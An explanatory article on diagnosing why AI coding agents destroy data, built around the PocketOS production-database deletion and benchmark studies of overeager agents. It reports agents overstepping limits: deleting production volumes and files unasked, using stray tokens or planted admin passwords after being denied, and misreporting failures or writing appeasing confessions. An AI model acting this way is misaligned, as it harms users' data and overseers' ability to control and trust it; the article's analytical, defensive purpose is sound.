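# How to tell why an AI coding agent destroyed data

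## One deleted database and five possible causes

An AI coding agent is a program in which a language model does software work for a person by reading files, writing code and running commands on a real computer. Those commands can destroy data. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) catalogues 199 incidents with AI agents of all kinds, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Seventy-two did harm in actual use, and the most common harm was data loss, with 32 cases. The catalogue covers only incidents that people chose to publish, so the true number is presumably higher.

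It is usually easy to establish that a database is gone but harder to establish why, because quite different failures can have the same result. The agent may have taken a modest request as permission for a large deletion. It may have been wrong about which system it was working on. Its command may have affected more data than it intended. It may have deleted the data even though someone had forbidden it. Or a stranger may have planted an instruction to delete the data in a file or web page that the agent read. Commentators have used most of these explanations for a single deletion, at the software company PocketOS in April 2026.

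### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* listing dates the event to 24 April 2026 and uses the word "reportedly". That caution is justified because nearly everything known about the event comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and mostly from one post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote it the day after the deletion, when the last three months of data still seemed lost.

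The agent was Cursor, a commercial product, running on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some key or password was not the one a service required. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud provider Railway. To do that it needed an access token, a string of characters that proves a program has permission to act, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could do anything else. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identification number. Railway's system required no confirmation, and by Crane's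 account it took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database, the one used by the live system.

The deletion seemed to take the backups too, because Railway, by Crane's reading of its documentation, kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy he could still restore was three months old, and PocketOS went back to it. Crane spent the Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails, while his customers had people at the counter whose reservations they could not find. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway had not told him whether recovery was possible.

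On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message that Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reprinted. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) puts the restoration at about an hour. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains for Railway that the company keeps off-site copies against disasters whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the agent's request had set off a further deletion that made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. So for some days the founder, too, was wrong about what the command had done.

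### The parts of a coding agent

A diagnosis has to distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from Cursor. Claude is a language model, which takes in and produces text but cannot itself open a file or reach a server. Cursor is the harness, the software that assembles the model's input, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. The context is the exact text the model receives at a given step. At PocketOS it presumably included Cursor's standing instructions, the company's own project rules, the request, the contents of files the agent had opened and the output of earlier commands. It may have differed from the conversation on the user's screen, because a harness may shorten or summarise earlier material to make it fit, which is called compaction.

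The model acts by writing a tool call, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact a service. For many coding agents, the most powerful tool is the shell, a program that runs typed commands. Crane shows the `volumeDelete` request as a shell command that uses `curl`, a standard program for sending web requests. The harness runs each command and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes its next step. This repeats until the model writes an answer instead of a tool call.

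This loop produces a transcript, the record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in one session. The operating system, database or cloud provider may also keep a system log of what it executed. Crane published the command and a statement the agent wrote afterwards, but no transcript. Railway confirmed that the request carried a valid token and reached a production volume, but published no log. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was recovered. The explanations below all rely on this limited evidence.

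### The explanations in circulation

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in its incident monitor, gives the shortest explanation. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". It gives no evidence for this, and it misreports Crane's thirty hours without an answer from Railway as a thirty-hour outage. Abdelwahab supports the explanation better. He writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. An agent works from an interpretation of its task, he adds, and "that interpretation can drift". Railway has an obvious interest in blaming a misread task, but Crane also says that nobody requested a deletion, and the agent wrote the same in its statement. The request itself is missing,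 so it is unclear how far the agent strayed from it. "Find out why staging cannot log in" and "get staging working again, whatever it takes" are both routine tasks, but deleting a database would be a much greater departure from the first.

Another explanation is that the agent broke its rules. When Crane asked it why it had deleted the volume, its answer included "I violated every principle I was given." News coverage called this a confession, and Crane presents it as one. But the rule the agent quotes at length forbids "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, and deleting a cloud volume is not a git command. The agent applies the rule by analogy, calling the deletion far worse than the git operations listed. It also cites a rule against guessing, which is more relevant but does not mention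 deletion.

Later accounts describe broader prohibitions than Crane's post does. SecureWorld omits the word "git" and says the agent's rules forbade destructive commands in general. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* that the agent was reportedly told not to touch production, but Crane's post contains no such instruction. He does say that the rules in the confession fit Cursor's documented instructions and his own project rules, but he does not reproduce the project rules. So an explicit ban on what the agent did may well have existed, but nobody has published one. It is also unclear whether a confession is evidence at all, because AI agents can write what appeases the user, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out.

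The same statement also supports a different kind of explanation. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments". Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, counts this unchecked guess among the errors that turned a contained staging problem into a production loss, though in that account the failure began earlier, with the agent's access to PocketOS's live infrastructure. A mistaken guess is a plausible explanation because resetting a staging volume might have fixed a login problem in staging, while destroying the live database would not have. But the only direct evidence is a few sentences the agent wrote after the loss. A transcript would show where the agent got the ID. If the agent copied it from a staging configuration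 file, the file was misleading. The guess was much worse if the ID came from a list that marked the volume as production, and worse still if the agent had not looked anything up beforehand. Crane prints the first eight characters of the ID but doesn't say where it came from.

Crane himself emphasizes other causes, calling the incident "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". The evidence for the Railway failure is good because some of it predates the deletion. Eleven days earlier, a customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* on Railway's support forum that a database had two volumes attached to the same place. The customer had tried to delete one with `volumeDelete`, the same request the agent later used, and had deleted the one with the production data. The customer wrote in the first person and didn't mention AI. A Railway employee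 replied that the request deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Railway has since extended the window to `volumeDelete`, as it confirmed in a reply to sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*

Crane says every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists some that reach only one workspace, or only one project and environment. He says the token the agent used had the widest scope available, and concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice obvious. A token confined to staging would have stopped the agent. Crane thought his token could only manage domains, but none of the three types Abdelwahab describes is limited to a single kind of operation.

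Crane faults Cursor, citing its advertised guardrails and earlier failures, including a bug in a mode that should have kept the agent from acting without approval. These are relevant to the product's record but reveal little about the session of 24 April. Some writers partly blame PocketOS. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* refers to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane says nobody made that decision, and that the agent got the access from a powerful token in a file it could read.

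### From request to effect

These explanations are easier to compare once each is placed in the sequence of events. Every deletion by an agent involves five stages: what the user asked, how the agent understood it, what the agent believed about the environment, which command it issued, and what the command did. "Believed" and "meant" are shorthand here for what best explains the agent's text and commands, and imply nothing about whether the agent has an inner life.

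| Link | PocketOS, as far as the public record goes | Cause that enters here |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asked | A routine task in staging, exact wording unknown; rules only partly public | Ineffective prohibition; injected instruction |
| How the agent understood it | Deleting a volume was an acceptable fix | Broad reading |
| What it believed about the environment | The volume belonged to staging alone (the agent's later statement) | False picture |
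| Which command it issued | `volumeDelete` with the number of the production volume | Execution fault, if the command did not express what the agent meant |
| What the command did | Deleted the volume at once and made the backups look unavailable | Execution fault, if the command did more than the agent meant |

In a broad reading, the agent takes a request such as "clean up" to authorise more deletion than the user meant. If this was the cause at PocketOS, the agent took "solve this login problem" as permission to delete storage if that would help.

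A false picture is a wrong belief about the environment, whether the agent invented it, kept it after it had gone out of date or inferred it from silence. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which an agent at the online school DataTalks.Club ran `terraform destroy`, a command that tears down cloud infrastructure, using an outdated record of that infrastructure. The command deleted the production database along with the rest.

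An execution fault is a gap between what the agent meant a command to do and what the command did. A typical example is a delete command that follows a link out of the folder it was meant to empty. In the PocketOS case, an execution fault is hard to distinguish from a false picture because the agent's statement fits both. If the agent was wrong about which volume the ID referred to, it had a false picture. If it had the right volume in mind but thought that `volumeDelete` would remove only the staging part, or that Railway would hold the deletion for 48 hours, the deletion was an execution fault.

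An ineffective prohibition is an explicit ban that failed, for whatever reason, to stop the agent from taking the banned action. In the best-known example, from July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change anything. An injected instruction is text that someone has planted in material the agent reads, in order to make it act against its user's wishes. Nobody has suggested one at PocketOS, and Leung and colleagues mark external manipulation as not applicable to the case. That is a reasonable reading of Crane's post, but it is not based on an inspection of the files the agent opened, which nobody has published.

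The table has no row for vendor failures because the chain follows the agent. Vendor failures affect how much damage an error at each link can do. A broad token gives the agent permission to run a bad command, and immediate deletion means the data is gone before anyone can undo the mistake.

The chain can also be used to define "misinterpretation" and "malfunction". In a misinterpretation, the agent understands the environment correctly and does what it meant to do, but the user rejects its reading of the request. For example, a user says "free up some space" and the agent deletes all old log files, which the user wanted to keep. In a malfunction, the agent means to do something the user would accept, but a false picture of the environment or an execution fault leads to the loss. For example, an agent sets out to delete a temporary folder as the user asked, but empties the home directory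 because it has the wrong path.

By the agent's own account, the PocketOS deletion combined a misinterpretation with a malfunction. The agent was wrong about what it was deleting, which rules out a pure misinterpretation. It was also pursuing an aim that Crane apparently rejects, since he objects to its having deleted anything on its own initiative, and that rules out a pure malfunction. The harm required both errors, because a correct belief would have left PocketOS with only the annoyance of losing a staging volume that nobody had asked the agent to delete, and if the agent had kept to the request, its ignorance about volumes would have harmed no one.

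Another reason prohibitions fit the two terms badly is that a failed ban is an outcome with several possible causes. Compaction may have removed the ban from the context. This happened to an assistant in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, which lost its owner's instruction to only suggest deletions and then deleted more than 200 e-mails. The agent may have thought the ban covered something else, such as git commands, which is a misinterpretation. It may have tried to follow the ban but mistaken production for staging, which is a malfunction. Or it may have had the ban in its context, understood that it applied, and gone ahead anyway. People usually mean this last case when they say an agent ignored its instructions, and neither term describes it.

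Injected instructions are hard to classify under the definitions at the first link. The agent may read the planted text correctly, know the state of every disk and database, and issue a command that works as it should. Its mistake is about who made the request. This could be called a misinterpretation, because the agent treated a stranger's words as part of its task, or a malfunction, because it had a false belief about where the words came from, but neither label covers the attacker's role.

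### One cause or several

Many people who study accidents would object to picking one of these causes. In systems safety, a tradition that grew up around aircraft, plants and other complicated machinery, an accident results from several conditions together, each harmless or at least survivable without the others. On this view, naming one condition as the cause means choosing where to stop asking, and people tend to stop at whoever acted last. The PocketOS crisis fits this view because it needed all five conditions: the mismatch, the stray token, the token's wide scope, the guess about the volume and the immediate deletion. Crane says that it "isn't a story about one bad agent or one bad API". Leung and colleagues describe a layered failure, in which the agent could reach a token that was too powerful and the provider's storage exposed the data and its backups to the same call. Kaya and colleagues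 complain that most discussion of such incidents focuses on the agent and treats the database as a passive victim. In the three incidents they describe (PocketOS, Replit and DataTalks.Club), instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer that the agent could not reach saved the data.

Experimental evidence also supports this. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents as offline simulations, ran five current models in them, and collected 208 sessions that ended in harm. They returned to the first harmful step of each session and had the same model choose that step again five times with one element changed, such as by adding a warning or removing the request for the step. An element counted as a cause if the change at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. They found at least one cause in 118 sessions, and two or more in 62 of those, or just over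 half.

Their catalogue, in contrast, gives every incident a single root cause, chosen by a rule that picks the cause closest to the agent's decision. Deleting the wrong database counts as a "wrong target" even if the task was unclear. Counting causes requires some such rule, but the choice of rule determines what the counts measure. The rule also leaves some doubt about individual labels. When another model labelled 72 of the incidents from scratch, it chose the same root cause in 55.

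Studies have not settled how much of the cause lies with the agent and how much with its surroundings. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the models explained 2%. Kaya and colleagues found a larger difference between models when they set six small ones to work on nine database systems in their default configurations. Permanent loss occurred in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, and the rate varied as widely between models as between database systems. The five models in Wang's simulations were all recent products of large vendors and were closer to one another in ability than Kaya's six. Wang's percentages depend on which models and incidents were compared, so they cannot be applied to PocketOS.

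The practical reply to the systems view is that different causes need different fixes. Wang and colleagues make the same point: the right remedy for a deletion depends on whether the model was careless, had more permissions than it needed or got its task wrong. If the agent read the request too broadly, the user can write a narrower one or the harness can ask before it deletes. If the agent had a false picture of the situation, it needs information at the right moment, such as a warning in the tool's output that this volume is production. Execution faults call for previews and commands that can be undone. If the agent broke a prohibition in the prompt, the permissions have to enforce it instead. If the agent followed injected text, the fix is to control what it may do with material from strangers.

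A fix that addresses the wrong cause can be nearly useless. In the incidents that the five models repeated most readily, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. When the user's message repeated the rule, harm still occurred in 67% to 80%. Adding a note after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the other models improved less, with harm in up to 62% of sessions. Someone who concludes from PocketOS that the agent disobeyed will be tempted to write stricter rules, but these would probably have made little difference if the agent did not know that it was looking at production.

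Some remedies work whatever the cause. A 48-hour delay on deletions would have spared PocketOS a weekend of disruption under every proposed diagnosis, and Railway introduced one without waiting to learn which was right. SecureWorld starts from the broken rule and recommends narrower tokens and separate backups, as would someone who blamed the unchecked guess. This is a strong argument for building barriers first but a weaker one against diagnosis, because a barrier limits what an agent can destroy without removing whatever made it try. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave their agents restricted accounts. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent read the password and used it, mostly after the database had denied it a request. That is rare overall, but one model did so in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. The PocketOS agent had also run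 into a credential problem and looked for a token that worked.

Another reason to separate the causes is to settle who pays for the loss. Crane had contacted lawyers within two days, and an insurer that covers such a loss may try to recover the money from a vendor. Leung and colleagues stress that such a claim requires someone to prove what the system contained and could do at the time.

Even if the loss had several causes, we can tell them apart by asking, for each one, whether the loss would have happened without it. For the immediate deletion at PocketOS, the answer is fairly clear, because Crane could have undone the damage himself if the delay had been in place. For the agent's reading of the task, its belief about the volume, and the rules, the answer depends on the request, context and transcript, which nobody has published.

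## First diagnosis: the agent read the request too broadly

People often ask for a result and leave the steps to whoever does the work. Someone who says "Clean up this folder" wants a tidy folder but hasn't said which files are rubbish. Read literally, "Fix the build" allows anything that makes the build succeed. "Reset" means returning to an earlier state, but it doesn't specify how much later work may be lost. "Sync" means making two places match, which a program can do by copying missing files to one place or by deleting extra files from the other. An agent that reads such a request broadly can destroy data even if it understands the state of the computer correctly. It deletes what it meant to delete and reports success.

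The best evidence that wording matters comes from experiments that changed only the wording. For *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues built 69 families of operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or restarting a deployment. They wrote 32 versions of each request and kept the files, tools and correct answer the same. Some versions named the exact object, while others used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. When the agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs with named objects, but in only 8.6% with the vaguest references. Vagueness about the operation lowered the rate less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Not every wrong guess was a broad reading, since an agent can delete one branch, as requested, and pick the wrong one. However, the agents also exceeded the necessary scope more often, in 87.0% of runs with the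 vaguest references against 31.4% with named objects.

Newer agents show the same pattern. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, on 128 operations tasks. When the user named the target, the agents proposed an action outside the permitted scope in 0% to 3% of requests. When the agents had to infer the targets from a range of ticket numbers, the rate was 34% to 63%. In one task the user asked an agent to remove stale experiment files, meaning only the user's own, but the agent set out to delete a colleague's as well. Both studies used deliberately ambiguous requests, so their rates are much higher than in ordinary work. *Wink* (Nanda, Maddila and colleagues, 2026) found unrequested changes of any kind in 6.6% of sampled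 sessions at Meta.

### What the records have to show

An agent can read a vague request too broadly, but the vagueness alone doesn't prove that it did. Applying this diagnosis to a particular deletion requires evidence on five points.

| Criterion | Record that supports it | Finding that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent named its target before acting | A message, reasoning trace or tool call in the transcript that identifies the objects before the deletion | The agent deleted by a pattern without listing the matches, or first mentioned the objects after the loss |
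| Its picture of the target was accurate | Earlier tool results that agree with the real state of the system at that moment | The agent took production for staging, or an only copy for a duplicate |
| The command removed exactly that target | A system log, or a comparison of files before and after, that matches the agent's list | Something else disappeared too |
| No ban covered the deletion | The full context, with the harness's standing instructions and the project's rules | A rule against the deletion, even one that compaction had removed by then |
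| A narrower wording would have prevented it | Runs of the same task in which the request states the limit and the agent keeps to it | The agent deletes the same objects despite the stated limit |

An agent that seems to have read a request too broadly may instead have misunderstood what it was deleting. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by asking them to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk, and one, `.env.old`, held the only copy of the credentials for a production system. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, and three of the four products tested destroyed the credentials. An agent could have done this because it read "tidy up" too broadly, or because it inferred from the name that `.env.old` was an outdated duplicate. A list of deleted files can't distinguish between these explanations, so the investigator needs the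 transcript to see whether the agent opened the file and looked for another copy.

Prohibitions can be just as easy to miss. In another of Qu and colleagues' cleanup tasks, an agent deleted a folder called `legacy` as temporary leftovers, although a file in it contained the words "do not delete". That marker makes this a case of an ineffective prohibition, even though the agent's justification sounds as if it read the request too broadly.

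The best evidence on narrower wording comes from Yang and colleagues, who added a sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, then reran all 128 tasks with each product. In those 384 runs, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. But the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they stated exactly the limits that mattered. A real user would have to think of those limits beforehand. Qu and colleagues found a less reliable effect. In 76 matched pairs of tasks, removing an explicit statement of scope raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. But in their main set of 500 tasks, where other features also varied, the rates with and without explicit limits differed by only about three percentage points for the two models they compared, too little to distinguish from chance.

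Showing that a narrower request prevents the deletion doesn't by itself prove that the agent read the original request too broadly, because a narrower request can also stop an agent that is mistaken about the system. "Don't delete anything" would probably have saved the PocketOS database whatever the agent believed about it. Ji and colleagues attribute that loss to an instruction that failed to confine the agent to staging, but "touch only staging" would not have stopped an agent that thought the volume belonged only to staging.

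### Deletions that fit, and some that only seem to

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one of the clearest cases, taken from Anthropic's internal incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in git, and they can exist both on a developer's machine and on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a delete command. Anthropic comments that the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent had just listed the server's branches, so it probably knew where they were, and nothing in the account suggests that the command malfunctioned. The most likely error is therefore that the agent read "clean up" too broadly. However, Anthropic adapted its examples from the log and did not publish the transcript, so outsiders cannot check whether the pattern matched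 more branches than the agent expected.

The same log contains a superficially similar case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent had no doubt about the action the user wanted, but it guessed which job belonged to the user. If it guessed wrong, the cause was a false belief about whose job it was rather than too broad a reading of the request.

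*Agent deletes critical files without confirmation* (IAmX, 2025), a Cursor user's first-hand account from December 2025, describes another probable broad reading. The user asked whether any of the changes were unnecessary and could now be deleted, expecting a list. The agent deleted a 16-megabyte database dump, a file that holds a copy of a database's contents. It had good reason to recognise the file as a dump, because the name ended in `.sql` and contained a date and time. An execution fault is less likely because the agent deleted the file directly, not through a shell command. A Cursor employee replied that AI may misinterpret instructions and that long conversations can confuse it with contradictory information. IAmX confirmed that the conversation was long but recalled that it was mostly about creating files. The report includes no transcript, so it remains possible that the agent wrongly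 believed another copy existed.

The evidence is weaker in a third case, which a user describes in *Cursor use Git to revert your work w/o confirmation*. After a failed experiment, the user asked Cursor to go back to the previous state. The agent ran `git restore .`, which discards unstaged changes to every tracked file in the current folder, and the user lost three days of work. The agent may have taken "previous state" to mean the last version saved in Git, knowing that other work would be lost too. Or it may have believed that the experiment was the only work not saved in Git, or that the command would undo only its own edits. If the transcript showed a list of changed files just before the command, the broad reading would be much more likely.

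Users who blame their own wording can also be wrong. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a Codex user blames the loss of a small folder on a prompt with phrases such as "Clean generated/source-control junk". But the quoted phrases concern the code repository, and the folder was outside the task's scope. A wrong path would explain the loss at least as well as a broad reading of "clean".

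### SWE-Misbehavior and the effect of the harness

A broader measurement appeared in October 2026. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, assembled 7,427 tasks from 115 real code repositories. Some ask the agent to complete a function, others to delete, add or rearrange files, and others to run or test existing code. The researchers check for eleven kinds of violation:

- **Code:** invalid syntax, and unintended changes to the surrounding code, to a function's interface or to its existing text.
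- **Files:** creating, changing or deleting files without a request, and reading too few or too many.
- **System and task:** needless changes to the computing environment, excessive use of resources, and failure to do the task.

The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three harnesses (smolagents, OpenHands and Agno), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. The most common violation was reading the wrong set of files, which occurred in up to 98.5% of cases. Agents made unrequested deletions in 3.5% to 24% of the file-management tasks, depending on the model and harness. All four models date from 2025, so these rates describe older agents.

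Those deletions came almost entirely from one type of task. When the request gave the path of the file to delete, no model in smolagents or OpenHands removed anything else. In a different task, the researchers moved a file from another repository into a package, which broke the file's references to other code. They then asked the agent to delete any files with references that could not be resolved. The agent deleted files it had not been asked to delete in 26% to 92% of these runs.

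The request gave a fairly exact test for what to delete, so these deletions don't clearly count as broad readings. Do and colleagues report that agents often skipped the analysis of references and removed the wrong file, which would mean the agents had a false picture of the files. Their figures complicate that explanation. GPT-5 in smolagents failed to read the right files in only 2% of these runs, yet it made unrequested deletions in 92%. Qwen in OpenHands failed to read the right files in 100% of runs and made unrequested deletions in 26%. The deletion measure compares the files before and after a run, so it counts losses reliably but cannot show why an agent chose a file.

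Changing the harness while keeping the same model had a large effect, which varied by model. GPT-5 made unrequested deletions in 24% of file-management tasks in smolagents, 16.5% in OpenHands and 12% in Agno. Gemini's rates were 8%, 17% and 3.5%, so moving from smolagents to OpenHands reduced deletions for GPT-5 but increased them for Gemini. Agno's low rates are partly misleading, because agents in that harness failed at least 70% of these tasks and so had fewer occasions to delete anything. On tasks that involved running or testing code, the researchers recorded needless changes to the environment in 53% of Gemini's runs in OpenHands, compared with 11% in smolagents. They link the difference to OpenHands' file tool, which allows writing even when a task requires only reading. This comparison is less reliable than the one for deletions because another language model judged the violations,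 and its agreement with human reviewers was no better than chance after adjusting for how rare violations were.

Qu and colleagues found an even larger gap. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of completed runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. "The model misunderstood the request" is therefore an incomplete diagnosis. The harness adds its own instructions, which may change how the model reads the user's words, and it provides the model's tools and chances to ask the user questions.

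General cautions in the prompt are a poor substitute for a precise request. Do and colleagues gave Gemini a list of rules, including one to delete files only "when clearly required". With these rules, Gemini's rate of unrequested deletions across all tasks fell from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents. A rule like this still leaves the agent to decide what the task requires, just as a request to "clean up" does.

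### A working rule for what a request authorises

Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews risky commands in place of the user. This mode is now the default on most plans for individuals and teams, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic tightened the mode in June 2026, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026). Anthropic's release notes list four git commands that the mode now blocks when the user "didn't ask to discard local work": `git reset --hard` and `git checkout -- .`, which discard uncommitted edits; `git clean -fd`, which deletes files that git doesn't track; and `git stash drop`, which deletes work a developer has set aside. The mode also blocks `terraform destroy` and two similar commands unless the user asked to tear down that specific stack, or group of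 cloud resources.

Under this rule, permission must cover the loss as well as the goal. A user who asks an agent to bring a branch up to date has not agreed to lose unsaved edits, even if `git reset --hard` might achieve the update. For cloud resources, the user must also have identified what may be deleted. The notes also bar the agent from amending a commit (a saved version in git) unless it made that commit in the same session.

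This gives an investigator a simple way to compare a request with a deletion. If the user mentioned neither the loss nor the object, the agent went beyond the request, regardless of its reasoning. By this standard, IAmX's question did not authorise any deletion. Under Anthropic's similar general instructions to the classifier, "can we fix this?" counts as a question, and "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. The rule is less helpful for the user who wanted to undo an experiment, because that user did ask to discard some local work and the dispute is about how much.

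The rule is for deciding when an agent should stop, and stopping unnecessarily usually does less harm than deleting unnecessarily. It is too strict as an account of what people mean, since most people who say "clean up my branches" do want some branches deleted.

The classifier can also make the mistake that the rule is meant to prevent. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real actions that had gone too far, it let 17% through. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. Yang and colleagues later tested a version of Claude Code released after the June change, on tasks mostly outside the commands listed in that change, and the classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions. The corresponding checkers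 in Codex and Qwen Code approved 93% and 80%. When the researchers wrote the limits into the requests, the three products approved 8% to 26% of the same actions.

### Misreading or poor judgement

Many engineers would object that the agent in these cases understood the words well enough and judged badly, since a competent colleague asked to clean up old branches would not delete them from a shared server without checking. An agent has misread the request if it takes the deletion to be part of it, and has judged badly if it deletes without deciding whether the request covers it, or despite noticing that the user might object. Anthropic's term "overeager" covers both, since it applies to any agent that understands the user's goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve.

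Ji and colleagues provide some support for the objection. They varied the wording of requests and found that agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the operation was on a contained system and 64.0% when it was on a shared or production one. A careful engineer would hesitate more before touching production, even if the request were equally clear. Codex-5.1-mini also asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in another harness, OpenCode. The requests were the same, so the difference is hard to attribute to their vocabulary. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask.

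However, Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions in their study broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in the output of earlier commands. A competent engineer with only that information could not have known the limits either. Such an engineer might have asked, so the agents' judgement can still be criticised, but the agents respected the limits in every run once they had been told about them. The standard of a competent engineer is also imprecise. When two people reviewed 50 of Qu and colleagues' runs, one considered 15 overeager and the other 19, and they disagreed about six.

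In a single incident, the most useful evidence is what the agent wrote before the deletion. "The user wants the old branches removed, including the remote ones" indicates a misreading. "They probably mean local branches, but the remote ones are stale too" indicates poor judgement, as does asking the user a question and then deleting before they answer. Earlier messages can also make a broad reading easier to understand, for example if the user had already approved removing other remote branches that day. The agent's written reasoning isn't proof, though, because it may leave out what influenced the choice.

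Often the evidence doesn't show whether the agent misread the request or saw the doubt and went ahead anyway. The agent may write only "Cleaning up old branches" before issuing the command, which is consistent with both explanations. Testing different wordings doesn't help, because a narrower request would have stopped the agent in either case. The Claude Code rule establishes that the agent exceeded its permission, but not whether the agent knew. An investigator can then conclude that the agent deleted more than the user authorised, but should leave open whether the cause was misreading or poor judgement. Requiring confirmation before deletion addresses both causes, so the distinction matters more for assigning blame. If the agent misread a vague request, the person who wrote it bears some responsibility. If the agent saw the doubt and went ahead, responsibility lies mainly with those who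 built the model and the harness.

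## Second diagnosis: the agent had a false picture of its environment

An agent can keep to the request and still destroy data because it is wrong about the system it is working on. It may delete a folder it mistakes for a spare copy, or reset a live database it mistakes for a test one. Its plan would have been sensible if it had been right about the system.

This diagnosis covers only false beliefs about things a machine can observe, such as whether a folder exists, which volume an ID refers to, or whether a file has a second copy. Without that limit, it would cover almost any mistake. One could say, for instance, that an agent that reads "clean up" too broadly has a false belief about what the user wants. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes the same distinction when it corrects the notes that agents keep between tasks. The tool checks notes about observable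 facts with read-only commands, and asks the developer about notes that concern the developer's intentions.

### Three kinds of false picture

An investigator can start by writing down a claim that would have made the deletion harmless if true, for example "this volume belongs only to staging", and then look for that claim in everything the agent received before the deletion. Tool results matter most, but the claim may also have come from a user's message, a project file or a note from an earlier session.

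| Kind | What the search finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | The claim is absent from everything the agent received | The agent relies on a nightly backup that nothing mentions |
| Outdated | An earlier result supports the claim, but a later change superseded it | The agent saw an empty folder, and a colleague has since put files in it |
| Inferred from silence | The agent ran a command to bring the state about, no result confirms that it worked, and the real state contradicts the claim | The agent tried to make a backup, saw no error and deleted the original |

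To show that the agent invented a claim, an investigator has to search the original tool results as well as the context at the moment of deletion, because compaction may have removed the result that supported the claim. A faulty summary can also introduce a claim that no tool result contained. The PocketOS agent later wrote that it had guessed and had not checked. If that statement is accurate, the agent's belief about its volume would count as invented.

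Sometimes the search finds an error message where the fact should be. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system whose model turned errors into fluent, plausible reports for the user. People reading the output caught about 70% of the system's silent failures, while its automated checks kept passing through most of the incidents. The paper covers only one system, which was not a coding agent, but its findings are a reason to read the tool results themselves rather than the agent's summary of them.

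*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines exactly when an agent's picture is outdated. Let `o_i` be what the agent saw when it read a resource `R` at step `i`. The observation is stale at a later step `j` if it is still in the context and `o_i ≠ read_j(R)`, meaning that a fresh read would return something else. In the paper's example, an agent reads a shop's configuration file, which sets free shipping for orders of 100 or more. An edit the agent doesn't see then lowers the threshold to 50, and the agent still answers that an order of 60 does not qualify.

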